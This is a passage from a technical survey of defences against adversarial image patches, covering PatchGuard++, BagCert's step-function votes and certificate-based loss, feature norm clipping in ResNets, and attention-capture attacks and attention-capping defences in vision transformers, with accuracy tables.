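The shape of the patch matters less, provided the defender knows it and sets the window's height and width separately. Xiang and colleagues tried nine rectangular patches of about 2,300 pixels, from 16 × 144 to 144 × 16, and certified accuracy on ImageNette stayed between 78.0% and 80.7%.

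### Several patches

Two small patches that lie far apart cause the same problem as one patch that is too large. The attacker can give B a score of 1,000 in two distant regions, and a single window can remove only one of them. A window large enough to cover both patches would also cover everything between them, so for patches in opposite corners it would mask the whole image.

The variant close to a trimmed mean instead removes each class's highest individual scores, wherever they lie. For two 32-pixel patches on BagNet-17, it removes up to 72 scores per class. In Image 1 this works as well as a window, because A's evidence is evenly spread. If two patches touch one region each, removing two scores per class again guarantees 36 to 16. Xiang and colleagues expect this variant to certify fewer real images, but they give no measurements. To handle two patches, clipping and voting need only a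 larger k.

Masking is also less suitable when the attacker wants to hide an object instead of changing its label. *DetectorGuard* mentions robust masking as an option but by default only replaces negative scores with zero. A hiding attack succeeds by reducing the evidence for an object, and a mask would reduce it further. If A in Image 1 were the object to detect, the limit at zero would guarantee 48 points of evidence, while masking would guarantee only 36. The limit at zero also works for multiple patches, because the defender can subtract the evidence in every region the patches touch.

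For an object it certifies, *DetectorGuard* either finds at least part of the object or raises an alarm, but few objects qualify. With the object detector YOLOv4 on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs, it certified 24.6% of objects against a 32-pixel patch far from the object, but only 7.5% against a patch on top of it.

### Raising an alarm with PatchGuard++

Classifiers are also easier to certify if an alarm counts as a success. PatchGuard++ (Xiang et al., 2021) detects patches without trying to recover the right label. It classifies the image with BagNet-33, then moves a mask over the grid of local features and classifies again at every position. This time the mask removes the same window for all classes. If any masked prediction differs from the original and has confidence above a threshold τ, PatchGuard++ raises an alarm. Otherwise, it returns the original prediction.

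Under the same attack as before, B wins on Image 1 by 50 to 48 without a mask. When the mask covers the patch, A wins by 48 to 16, and this disagreement sets off the alarm if the masked prediction is confident enough.

An image is certified if every masked prediction on the clean version is correct and has a confidence above τ. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, one of the masks covers all the features it affects. The prediction with that mask is the same as on the clean image, so it is correct and confident. The unmasked prediction either matches it and is correct, or differs from it and triggers the alarm. The proof does not require a limit on the size of scores, because it relies on a prediction the patch cannot affect.

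The table gives results for 2% patches on ImageNette and ImageNet and 2.4% patches on CIFAR-10. Here, "certified" means that the system is guaranteed to return the right label or raise an alarm.

| τ | ImageNette, clean | ImageNette, certified | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96.9% | 87.7% | 62.9% | 28.0% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
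| 0.7 | 96.6% | 90.2% | 62.7% | 32.0% | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| 0.6 | 96.1% | 91.8% | 62.1% | 35.5% | 80.2% | 74.3% |

Lowering τ lets more masked predictions count. This certifies more images but causes more false alarms, which reduce clean accuracy. At τ = 0.3, PatchGuard++ certified 45.4% of ImageNet images with 56.1% clean accuracy. PatchGuard certified 26.0% with 54.6% clean accuracy, but it used smaller regions. On ImageNette, where both used 33-pixel regions, PatchGuard had 96.3% clean and 86.0% certified accuracy, while PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.6 had 96.1% and 91.8%.

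The higher figures come with a weaker guarantee. An attacker who can't force a wrong label may still trigger the alarm at will. That is acceptable in a car that can hand control to its driver, but less so in a system with nobody to take over. Image 2 would also cause a false alarm even with no patch present, because covering A's only region changes the winner to B.

Minority Report, an earlier defence by McCoyd and colleagues, checks for the same kind of disagreement but masks pixels instead of features, so it must rerun the whole network for every mask. On CIFAR-10, one of its settings reached 78.8% clean accuracy and 77.6% certified accuracy, slightly above the 78.0% and 76.3% of PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.5. Xiang and colleagues estimated that it needs 100 times as much computation as PatchGuard++, too much for images as large as ImageNet's.

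## 2021: training the network with the bound in place

Clipped BagNet, column voting and PatchGuard all have settings to tune after training, such as the shape of a squashing curve or a threshold for votes or masks. PatchGuard's extra training with a mask helps, but it comes after ordinary training. Metzen and Yatsura wanted to train the network for the certificate from the start. Chiang and colleagues had done this in 2020, but clean accuracy fell sharply. Metzen and Yatsura's defence, BagCert, trains a BagNet-like network with a hard limit on its local scores in place, using a loss function derived from the certificate.

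### A network that outputs zeros and ones

BagCert starts from a ResNet and replaces most of the 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels, as BagNet does. For CIFAR-10, every layer uses a stride of 1, so a 32 × 32 pixel image gives a 32 × 32 grid of 1,024 heavily overlapping regions. The regions are between 5 and 13 pixels wide, depending on how many 3×3 kernels remain. For ImageNet, two layers use a stride of 2, so the grid is 56 × 56 and the narrowest regions are 17 pixels wide.

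The last operation in each region is a step function, which turns negative scores into 0 and all others into 1. BagCert then adds up these votes for each class. As in de-randomized smoothing, a region may vote for several classes or for none. The threshold is fixed at zero, so the designer doesn't have to choose one, and the network learns during training to put its scores on the right side of it.

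Unlike de-randomized smoothing, BagCert gets all the votes from one pass through the network.

### Training through a step

Training works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the loss. A step function blocks this calculation. If a region's score rises from −3 to −1, its vote stays at 0, so the slope is zero and the weights get no correction.

Metzen and Yatsura use the step function to compute the network's votes, but when they compute gradients for training, they replace its slope with that of the sigmoid, s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The sigmoid's slope is s(x)(1 − s(x)), which is 0.25 at a score of 0, about 0.1 at 2 or −2, and 0.002 at 6 or −6. Regions close to changing their vote therefore get the largest corrections.

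This is a version of the straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville credit to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013). The basic form computes the slope as if the step passed its input on unchanged, so the slope is biased. Its sign is right with a single layer of steps but can be wrong with several. BagCert has steps only in its last layer, which is the more favourable case. Bengio and colleagues got better results with the basic form than when they also multiplied by the sigmoid's slope, but they were training a different kind of network, with random outputs.

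Some justification for using the sigmoid comes from *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), which relates such substitute slopes to networks with noise. If noise from a logistic distribution were added to each score before the step, the probability of a vote would follow the sigmoid exactly. Training with the sigmoid's slope is therefore roughly like training a network whose votes are slightly noisy.

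### Two tests for the same votes

In each region, the true class's lead over any rival class is 1, 0 or −1. At worst, a patch changes the lead to −1 in every region it touches. Metzen and Yatsura give two ways to check whether the true class still wins.

The window test looks at each patch position separately. It adds up the lead over all the regions outside the touched window and requires

lead outside the window > number of regions in the window

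for every position and every rival. This is the earlier condition U > k(H − L) with scores limited to 0 and 1.

The whole-image test uses only the total lead and the size of the largest window, k:

total lead > 2k.

This is Levine and Feizi's condition. Every image that passes it also passes the window test.

The reverse isn't true, because the whole-image test assumes that the true class was ahead in every touched region.

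Metzen and Yatsura illustrate the difference with a small example in which a patch touches three regions. The true class leads by 5 in total, but the whole-image test requires a lead of more than 6, so the image fails. The three touched regions contribute only 1 of those 5 points, so the lead outside them is 4. Setting all three to −1 leaves the true class ahead by 1. The window test requires only a lead greater than 0, so it certifies the image.

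The window test also benefits from the edges of the image, where a patch touches fewer regions. With 7-pixel regions, a 5-pixel patch in the middle of a CIFAR-10 image touches 11 × 11 = 121 regions, but in a corner it touches only 8 × 8 = 64. The whole-image test uses 121 for both positions.

Zhou and colleagues group BagCert with Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard as defences that calculate separate limits for each patch position, which they call the more precise approach. *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2023) also criticises the use of a single safety margin because it does not account for the patch's position.

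Metzen and Yatsura's proof also covers other ways of combining the votes, as long as raising a class's local scores can never lower its total. PatchGuard's mask qualifies at its default threshold of zero. It removes the window with the highest score, which leaves the smallest total possible after removing one window, and raising local scores can't lower that minimum. Metzen and Yatsura suggest training with such a mask as future work.

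### Checking every window quickly

A 5-pixel patch has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image, and the window test must check nine rival classes at each one. Adding as many as 121 regions every time would repeat a lot of work. A summed-area table avoids this by storing running totals. Each entry is the sum of all the leads above it and to its left, including its own.

| Leads in a 3 × 3 grid | Running totals |
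|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 2 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 2, 2, 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 5 |

The sum of the four leads in the bottom right corner is the grand total, 5, minus the total for the top row, 2, and the total for the left column, 2, plus the top left lead, 1. The top left lead is added back because both subtractions removed it: 5 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 2. The sum for a window of any size can be calculated from four totals in the same way.

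Metzen and Yatsura found that the window test did not noticeably increase running time. The shortcut works only if the touched regions form a rectangle, as they do for a rectangular patch. For irregular patches with very many possible positions, the whole-image test may be the only practical choice.

### Turning the certificate into a loss

Let m be the true class's total lead over its strongest rival. If the defender knew k in advance, the loss could be 1 when m is at most 2k and 0 otherwise. But this loss is itself a step function, and it would train the network for only one patch size.

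Metzen and Yatsura instead treat k as unknown and equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum R. An image with a lead of m passes the whole-image test for every k below m/2. The share of values for which it fails is therefore

1 − min(m/2, R)/R = 1 − min(m, 2R)/(2R).

Averaging over patch sizes has turned the step into a straight slope, so any increase in the lead lowers the loss until the image is safe against the largest patch considered. After dropping the constants and dividing by the number of regions N, the loss to minimise is

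−min(m/N, M), where M = 2R/N.

This is a margin loss, a common type of loss that falls as the lead grows until the lead reaches a target, here M. When the true class is behind, m is negative, and the real share of failures would stay at 1 however negative m became. The formula instead keeps rising, so training still has a gradient to follow on images that the network gets wrong.

The target M corresponds to a patch size. With 1,024 regions, M = 0.5 gives R = 256, which is a 16 × 16 window of regions. If the regions are 7 pixels wide, a 10-pixel patch touches a window of that size. At M = 1, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, until every region votes for the true class and against that class's strongest rival.

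Early in training on ImageNet, the network tended to settle on a useless solution, with nearly the same local scores for every region and class. Metzen and Yatsura added a second term to the loss to prevent this. The term equals the runner-up's share of the regions' votes minus the winner's. It is 0 when the two classes tie and reaches its minimum, −1, when every region votes for the winner and no other class. The term ignores which class is correct, so it only encourages the network to make a clear choice. They didn't need it for CIFAR-10.

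### Accuracy and speed

BagCert's best CIFAR-10 network, with 7-pixel regions and M = 0.5, reached 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches. On ImageNet, BagCert certified 22.9% of images against a 2% patch with the window test and 18.9% with the whole-image test. The paper's text doesn't give the clean accuracy on ImageNet, but *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on a later defence, reports 45.3%, using figures supplied by Metzen and Yatsura. Those figures also include a slightly different certified accuracy of 22.7%.

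| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified (2.4% patch) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified (2% patch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 84.2% | 9.3% | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| Column voting | 83.9% | 56.2% | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | 83.9% | 47.3% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| BagCert | 86.0% | 60.0% | 45.3% | 22.7% |

BagCert has the best results on CIFAR-10, but PatchGuard is ahead on ImageNet, with clean accuracy 9 points higher. Metzen and Yatsura reported that BagCert certified more ImageNet images than any earlier defence. However, they described PatchGuard as a filter added to a pretrained BagNet, which suggests they compared BagCert with a version without the extra training.

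BagCert certifies about half of the ImageNet images it classifies correctly, compared with 70% on CIFAR-10, even though the geometry favors ImageNet. A 32-pixel patch touches 144 of an ImageNet image's 3,136 regions, so the average lead across the other regions has to exceed only 0.05, compared with 0.13 on CIFAR-10. As with Clipped BagNet, the leads must be much smaller on ImageNet.

The effect of the training is hard to separate from that of other changes. BagCert certifies far more CIFAR-10 images than Clipped BagNet, which also limits the scores of small regions, but BagCert uses a finer grid, a different network and votes instead of squashed scores. With the whole-image test, its combinations of clean and certified accuracy closely follow those of de-randomized smoothing with square blocks. Metzen and Yatsura suspect that both methods are close to the best that this test allows. The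 similar results are only weak evidence for such a limit, but they do show that BagCert's accuracy advantage over de-randomized smoothing comes from the window test, which adds about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 without retraining.

The gain in speed is clearer. Metzen and Yatsura used BagCert to certify all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in about 43 seconds on one graphics processor, while block voting took 788 seconds and column voting took 28. *Towards Efficient Black-Box Robustness Evaluation and Certifying Robustness against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Yatsura, 2024) lists 40.6 seconds for the network with 7-pixel regions and 43.2 for the one with 9-pixel regions. BagCert took roughly 7 minutes to certify the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

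### Choosing the region size and the target

The table shows how region width affects certification against a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10. The required leads follow from the two tests and are averages per region, out of a maximum of 1.

| Region width | Regions touched, out of 1,024 | Total lead needed (whole-image test) | Lead needed outside the window (window test) | Time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
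| 5 | 81 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 39.0 s |
| 7 | 121 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 40.6 s |
| 9 | 169 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 43.2 s |
| 11 | 225 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 45.9 s |
| 13 | 289 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 48.5 s |

Metzen and Yatsura trained networks with M set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. On CIFAR-10, a smaller M generally gave higher clean accuracy, probably because the loss stops falling sooner for easy images, so harder ones have more influence on the weights. But M can also be too small for the region size. With 13-pixel regions and M = 0.5, the loss stops falling once an image's average lead reaches 0.5, although the whole-image test requires more than 0.56.

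The network with 7-pixel regions and M = 0.5 came close to the best certified accuracy at every patch size tested. It certified 72.9% of the images against 2 × 2 patches, according to *PatchCleanser*, and still certified some against 10 × 10 patches, which cover almost a tenth of the image. One trained network can therefore be used for several patch sizes, as with column voting.

### Patches of other shapes

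Attackers can also use non-square patches. Metzen and Yatsura tested eight rectangular patches on CIFAR-10, each covering 24 pixels. The table shows how many votes each of six of these patches can affect, for columns 4 pixels wide and for BagCert with 7-pixel regions.

| Patch (width × height) | Columns touched, out of 32 | Lead needed in column votes | BagCert regions touched, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
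| 24 × 1 | 27 | more than 54 | 210 |
| 12 × 2 | 15 | more than 30 | 144 |
| 6 × 4 | 9 | more than 18 | 120 |
| 4 × 6 | 7 | more than 14 | 120 |
| 2 × 12 | 5 | more than 10 | 144 |
| 1 × 24 | 4 | more than 8 | 210 |

Column voting does well against tall, narrow patches but can't certify any image against the widest one, because certification would require a lead of 54 votes and there are only 32 columns. Against the 12 × 2 patch, the vote would have to be nearly unanimous. In the tests, column voting's certified accuracy fell close to 0% for both shapes. BagCert certified at least 40% of the images for every shape.

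For this reason, Metzen and Yatsura don't consider column voting a general defence against patches, even though it does well against squares. The same objection applies to PatchGuard's masked version of column voting. Good results against square patches are weak evidence of security if the attacker can use a strip instead.

### Comparing the step with smoother limits

The certificate requires only that local scores lie between 0 and 1, so a smooth function could replace the step function. Metzen and Yatsura tested two, the sigmoid and the softmax. The sigmoid limits each class's score separately and is S-shaped like the tanh in Clipped BagNet. The softmax converts a region's scores into positive shares that add up to 1. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, for 75 epochs instead of the 350 used for the main CIFAR-10 results.

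| Function | Outcome of the five runs |
|---|---|
| Step | All five reached high clean and certified accuracy |
| Softmax | All five were stable but less accurate |
| Sigmoid | One came close to the step; four became unstable early and fell to chance level |

Metzen and Yatsura think that the softmax is too restrictive for small, ambiguous regions. Suppose a region shows only fur, which could belong to a cat or a dog. The step can give both classes a full point, which puts each a full point ahead of "ship". With the softmax, the classes share a single point, so if cat and dog split it equally, each leads "ship" by at most half a point. An attacker can still give the whole point to "ship" in every region the patch touches.

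The paper doesn't explain why the sigmoid failed, and it notes that more tuning might fix it. The experiment therefore shows that a network is easier to train with the step function, but not that one trained with the sigmoid has to be worse.

### The gap between attacked and certified accuracy

Metzen and Yatsura also attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with 5 × 5 patches. For each image, they chose the patch position and rival class for which the lead outside the window was smallest. They then adjusted the patch's pixels in 100 steps to increase the training loss. Yatsura plots accuracies under attack of roughly 60% to 80%, while the same networks have certified accuracies of roughly 30% to 60%.

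Some of this gap may come from the attack, which tries only one position and one rival class per image. The attack also relies on a gradient, which the step function doesn't provide. It presumably uses the sigmoid's gradient instead, as training does, and this may be a poor guide for the attack.

The certificate is also pessimistic, because it assumes that the patch can reverse every vote it touches. Metzen and Yatsura found that attacks usually reversed the votes in the middle of the window, but that votes near the edge were much harder to change. With 7-pixel regions, 40 of the 121 touched regions overlap the patch by only one row or column of pixels, and the rest of each of those regions is unchanged.

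Wider regions make this effect stronger. A 5 × 5 patch wholly inside a region covers 51% of it if the region is 7 pixels wide, but only 15% if it is 13 pixels wide. This may explain why attacked accuracy peaked at slightly wider regions than certified accuracy did. Across the networks, attacked accuracy rose and fell with clean accuracy but not with certified accuracy, so a designer who relied on attacks alone could choose a network with a much weaker guarantee.

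A better certificate could determine which votes the patch can actually change. Metzen and Yatsura suggest allowing scores between 0 and 1 and tracing their possible range through the network, as Chiang and colleagues did. But this would require extra passes through the network, and BagCert is fast because it needs only one.

### Later training for a certificate

Some later defences also train for the condition their certificate checks, but that condition involves masks over the image instead of a limited sum of votes. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) uses PatchCleanser, which certifies an image if the network classifies it correctly under every pair of masks in a fixed set. It therefore trains the classifier for high accuracy on images with two masks.

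*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* applies the same principle to road signs. During training, it covers the signs with random pairs of the defence's masks, favouring masks near the centre, where a sign has its number or symbol. This raised certified accuracy on a ResNet-50 from 4.8% to 60.0%, a gain similar to that on the smaller network. Like BagCert, it trains the network under the conditions used for certification, but it does not limit the network's local scores.

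## Since 2021: limiting a patch's influence in networks that see the whole image

Every certificate described so far relies on regions, columns or masked images that the patch can't touch. In ResNet-50 and vision transformers that process the whole image, the patch can affect every local score, so limiting those scores doesn't produce a certificate. Salman and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their transformer one column at a time. Other researchers give the network the whole image and limit the patch's influence inside it. They can't prove that this works, so they mostly measure accuracy under attack.

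Accuracy under attack means little if the attacker ignores the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker accounts for the defence, either by optimising the patch through the defended network or by targeting a weak point in the defence. For example, local gradient smoothing dampens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. When Yu and colleagues included the smoothing in the attacker's calculations, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.8% to 1.0%. A patch can work without sharp differences between pixels, so the attacker could find one that the smoothing did not dampen.

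Some defences include a step, such as erasing part of the image, that gives the attacker no gradient to follow. Yu and colleagues attacked such defences by applying that step when running the network but skipping it when computing gradients.

### Clipping the length of feature vectors

Yu and colleagues designed a defence called feature norm clipping for ordinary convolutional networks. It builds on their finding that universal patches produce feature vectors with very large norms, or lengths.

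A patch's effect stays concentrated around its own position, even in a network with very large receptive fields. The width of the receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the part with substantial influence grows only with the square root of that number, and its influence fades from the centre like a bell curve. Because the network then averages the features over all positions, an attack can change the prediction only if the few strongly affected positions outweigh the evidence from the rest of the image, so their feature vectors have to be long.

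Let R be the largest change that the patch makes to any feature vector, divided by the average length of the clean vectors. Yu and colleagues estimate that a successful attack needs

R > (n/√2) × s,

where n is the number of positions and s is the share of the patch's total effect that falls on the most affected position. The √2 comes from assuming that the weight vectors of the two classes are at right angles. A change that points equally towards the target class and away from the true one then counts for √2 times its length.

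If the patch affected every position equally, s would be 1/n and R would only have to exceed 0.71. For ResNet-50, which has 49 positions, Yu and colleagues calculated a minimum R of 2.2, which means about 6% of the effect falls on one position. The measured ratio exceeded this minimum in 99.2% of the images they tested. The formula is an estimate because it assumes that the feature vectors line up perfectly with the class weights.

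The effect also builds up with depth. In ResNet-50, the patch's relative effect averaged 1.05 at the end of the first of four stages and 3.39 at the end of the last. The defence therefore clips the vectors after every block of layers. It replaces each feature vector f with

f × min(1, αm/‖f‖),

where ‖f‖ is the vector's length, m is the average length over all positions in that layer, and α is a constant, usually between 1.0 and 1.1. A vector longer than α times the average shrinks to that length and keeps its direction. Suppose 48 vectors have length 10 and the patch gives the 49th a length of 200. The average is 13.9, so with α = 1.1 the long vector shrinks to 15.3.

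This limit is relative, because the patch's own vector raises the average. If the attacker could make that vector 21,000 long, its length after clipping would still be about 480, as much as the other 48 vectors combined. Clipping after each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks makes it hard for such a length to build up, but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with universal patches that cover 5% of the image.

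| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0.3% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 69.8% | 1.0% |
| Digital watermarking (erases the most salient areas) | 42.4% | 32.3% |
| PatchGuard's mask, 4 × 4 window | 67.0% | 33.8% |
| Feature norm clipping, α = 1.0 | 72.4% | 58.6% |
| Feature norm clipping, α = 1.1 | 73.3% | 59.6% |

Feature norm clipping lowers clean accuracy by about 3 points and adds about 5% to the computation. It needs no retraining, only an extra pass through the training data to adjust the network's normalisation statistics.

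The attacker knew about each defence but had a harder task than the attacker a certificate assumes, because one patch had to work on many images, in any position, and promote one chosen class. When Yu and colleagues designed a separate patch for each image, still meant to work in any position, accuracy fell from 58.3% to 50.6%. An attacker who also chose the position and accepted any wrong label could probably lower it further. The 59.6% in the table therefore isn't comparable with PatchGuard's certified accuracy.

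Clipping works less well when a patch spreads its effect or when the object produces short vectors. A patch four times as wide as it was high cut accuracy to 55.4%. In one failure, even the clipped patch outweighed the object, chocolate sauce, which has little visible texture. On CIFAR-10, combining the defence with training on attacked images raised accuracy under attack from 54.7% to 68.0%.

### Attention as an aggregation rule

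Ordinary averaging gives every position the same weight. A transformer calculates the weights from the image, so a patch can change its own weight as well as its content.

Each token xᵢ produces three vectors through multiplication by learned tables of weights: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Dot-product attention then computes

zᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / (exp(zᵢ₁) + … + exp(zᵢₙ))

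yᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢₙvₙ

where d is the number of entries in a key. The first line measures how well a query matches each key. The second, the softmax, turns those matches into positive weights that add up to 1. The third uses them to average the values, which gives the new version of token i. A layer usually runs several of these calculations side by side, each called a head.

The weights add up to 1 for each query, but the total weight that one key receives from all the queries can exceed 1. In a transformer with 197 tokens (196 for the squares of the image, plus a class token that collects evidence for the final decision), each key gets 0.5% of each query's attention if all the match scores are equal. If one key's score is 5 higher than the others, it gets 43%, and if it is 10 higher, 99%. If a square's key has that 10-point lead for every query, the square supplies 99% of every new token.

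A single key can be the best match for most of the queries, even though each query belongs to a different part of the image. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Give Me Your Attention* that the queries can form one cluster and the keys another, and that a key becomes the best match for most queries by moving towards their cluster.

They demonstrated this with random tokens whose entries had an average of μ. The queries were −w times the tokens and the keys were w times the tokens. If the attacker lowers every entry of one token by ε, its match with the queries rises on average by

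w²με√d.

Larger weights, a larger average and more dimensions therefore make the attack easier, as their simulations also showed. Trained transformers tend to have all three. In the first layer of ViT-B, the combined query and key weights can multiply a vector's length by up to 61, compared with 0.8 before training.

### Patches that capture attention

Standard attacks make little use of this weakness, because they follow the gradient of the network's error. Once a few keys dominate, the softmax is almost flat, so a small change in the patch hardly affects the attention weights. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through these weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values.

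In the Attention-Fool attack, the attacker also tries to increase the match between the queries and the patch's key, measured before the softmax. The attack targets all layers and heads at once, emphasizing those that are easiest to manipulate. One variant targets only the class token's query.

They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a 16-pixel patch in the top left corner that covered exactly one square, or 0.5% of the image. The table shows accuracy under increasingly strong attacks. DeiT has the same architecture as ViT but is trained differently. T and B stand for the tiny and base sizes. Momentum means each step of the attack also uses gradients from earlier steps.

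| Network | No attack | Random search | Gradient attack | Gradient attack with momentum | Momentum and class-token goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 70.8% | 55.1% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 18.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 49.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 44.0% | 19.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 57.3% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |

ViT-B's accuracy ranged from 49.8% to 0.1% depending on the attack, with the same images and patch size. Testing only with random search would have made the network seem far safer than it is.

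Momentum accounts for much of the drop, so the table alone doesn't prove that attention caused it. The ViT-B results without momentum are clearer evidence, because adding the class-token goal cut accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%. The comparison with ResNet-50 also depends on where the patch is, since a central patch could harm a convolutional network more than a corner patch would.

The most direct evidence comes from DETR, an object detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues optimised a patch only to attract attention in the transformer's first layer, not to change the detector's output. In one version of DETR, a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image lowered the detection score (mean average precision) from 54.4 to 2.1. The score ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the drop reflects worse detection elsewhere in the image.

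Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared attacks with ordinary damage to the image. They trained two networks of similar size, DeiT-small and ResNet-50, with the same method. They then corrupted some of the 196 squares with noise, blur and other natural effects, or let an attacker control one or more squares. The table covers only images that both networks had classified correctly, and gives the share that each then got wrong.

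| Network | 32 squares corrupted | 96 corrupted | All 196 corrupted | 1 square attacked | 2 attacked | 4 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 18.2% | 49.8% | 30.6% | 59.3% | 87.2% |
| DeiT-small | 1.8% | 7.4% | 38.9% | 61.5% | 95.4% | 100% |

The transformer was more robust than ResNet-50 to natural corruption but more vulnerable to attacks. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, which can give corrupted squares a low weight, while ResNet-50 has to treat them like any others. An attacker can use the same flexibility to give one square a high weight. *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity To Patch* (2023) found that natural corruptions such as random noise still reduced accuracy by more than 15%, even in transformers designed to be robust.

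Results from two other architectures support the explanation. MLP-Mixer divides the image into the same squares but has no attention, and a single attacked square fooled it about as often as it fooled ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer that limits attention to small windows of the image, was about as robust as the convolutional networks.

The attack on transformers works best when the patch lines up with the grid of squares. An aligned patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images, while a patch of the same size at a random position fooled it on 47.9%. On the smaller DeiT-tiny, a finished patch still worked on about 29% of images after it was moved sideways by 16 pixels, exactly one square, but on only about 2.5% after it was moved by one pixel. Someone with a printed sticker can't control this alignment, although they could use a larger sticker that covers whole squares wherever it lands.

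### Smoothing attention with a temperature

Researchers soon tried to change attention itself. In 2021, Mu and Wagner presented *Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention* (2021) at a machine learning workshop. Gu and colleagues proposed a simpler change, which divides every match by a temperature τ greater than 1 before the softmax:

aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ/τ) / (exp(zᵢ₁/τ) + … + exp(zᵢₙ/τ))

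Raising the temperature τ spreads attention more evenly, which makes a high weight harder to reach but doesn't set a maximum. With τ = 2, a key whose match score is 10 higher than the others gets 43% of the attention instead of 99%, but the attacker can get back to 99% by raising the lead to 20.

Gu and colleagues report that smoothing made ViT more robust at several temperatures and rarely reduced its clean accuracy. It barely helped Swin, whose local windows already limit one square's influence. They don't say whether the attacker optimised the patches against the smoothed network. If the patches targeted the original network, the benefit could be much smaller against an attacker who knew the temperature.

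### Capping each attention weight

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, set an actual maximum. Their Robust Attention Mechanism is for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. It replaces each match z with

z′ = ½ × (z/(1 + |z|) + 1) × c, where c = ln((n − 1) × T/(1 − T)).

The fraction z/(1 + |z|) always lies between −1 and 1, so z′ lies between 0 and c. In the worst case, one key has a match of c and the other n − 1 keys have matches of 0. The first key's weight is then

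eᶜ/(eᶜ + n − 1) = T.

No single weight can exceed T, whatever the image contains. With 197 tokens and the default T of 0.3, c is about 4.43. The best match then counts 84 times as much as each of the other 196 tokens, so its weight is 84/(84 + 196) = 0.3.

The mechanism also sets each attention weight to zero with probability 0.5. Networks often do this during training, but the mechanism also does it at inference, so a patch sometimes loses its connection to a particular token.

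In the main test, Yuan and colleagues placed a 150-pixel patch in the lower right corner of the image to try to make the network produce a false map of the whole scene. In one version of the attack, called Permute, the false map replaced every class in the true map with one that didn't appear in the image. The researchers measured the overlap between the network's output and the false map using mean intersection over union, a standard measure. Lower overlap means a more robust network.

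Without any defence, the overlap was 5.9% for a network without attention, 29.3% for one with local attention and 74.6% for one with global attention. These networks differ in other ways too, but two more results also suggest that attention increases the overlap. It was 40.4% for a convolutional network with an added global attention layer, and only 9.6% for PoolFormer, a transformer-like network that uses simple pooling instead of attention.

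The next table compares the cap with temperature smoothing. "Clean" is the overlap with the true map when there is no patch, and "attacked" is the overlap with the attacker's map.

| Network | Clean, no defence | Clean, temperature | Clean, cap and dropout | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, temperature | Attacked, cap and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional with global attention | 42.1% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 40.4% | 32.0% | 14.6% |
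| Segmenter (ViT) | 49.7% | 44.8% | 49.1% | 70.4% | 57.0% | 53.8% |
| UPerNet (DeiT) | 45.4% | 44.1% | 44.1% | 79.2% | 75.1% | 51.7% |
| UPerNet (Swin) | 47.6% | 47.4% | 46.8% | 22.8% | 18.0% | 14.3% |

The cap did better than the temperature in every attacked case and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.2 points. When the cap was combined with dropout, almost all of the benefit came from the cap. On SegFormer, another transformer, dropout alone lowered the attacker's overlap from 49.3% to 46.8%, the cap alone lowered it to 34.1%, and both together lowered it to 33.7%.

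However, preventing the attacker from producing a chosen map is easier than preserving the correct one. Under the same attack, SegFormer correctly labelled 7.6% of the pixels outside the patch without a defence and 13.9% with the defence, compared with 82.1% on clean images. The temperature lowered the figure to 3.2%. With Swin, the defence raised accuracy from 41.6% to 49.5%, so limiting attention to local windows improved accuracy more than capping the weights of global attention did.

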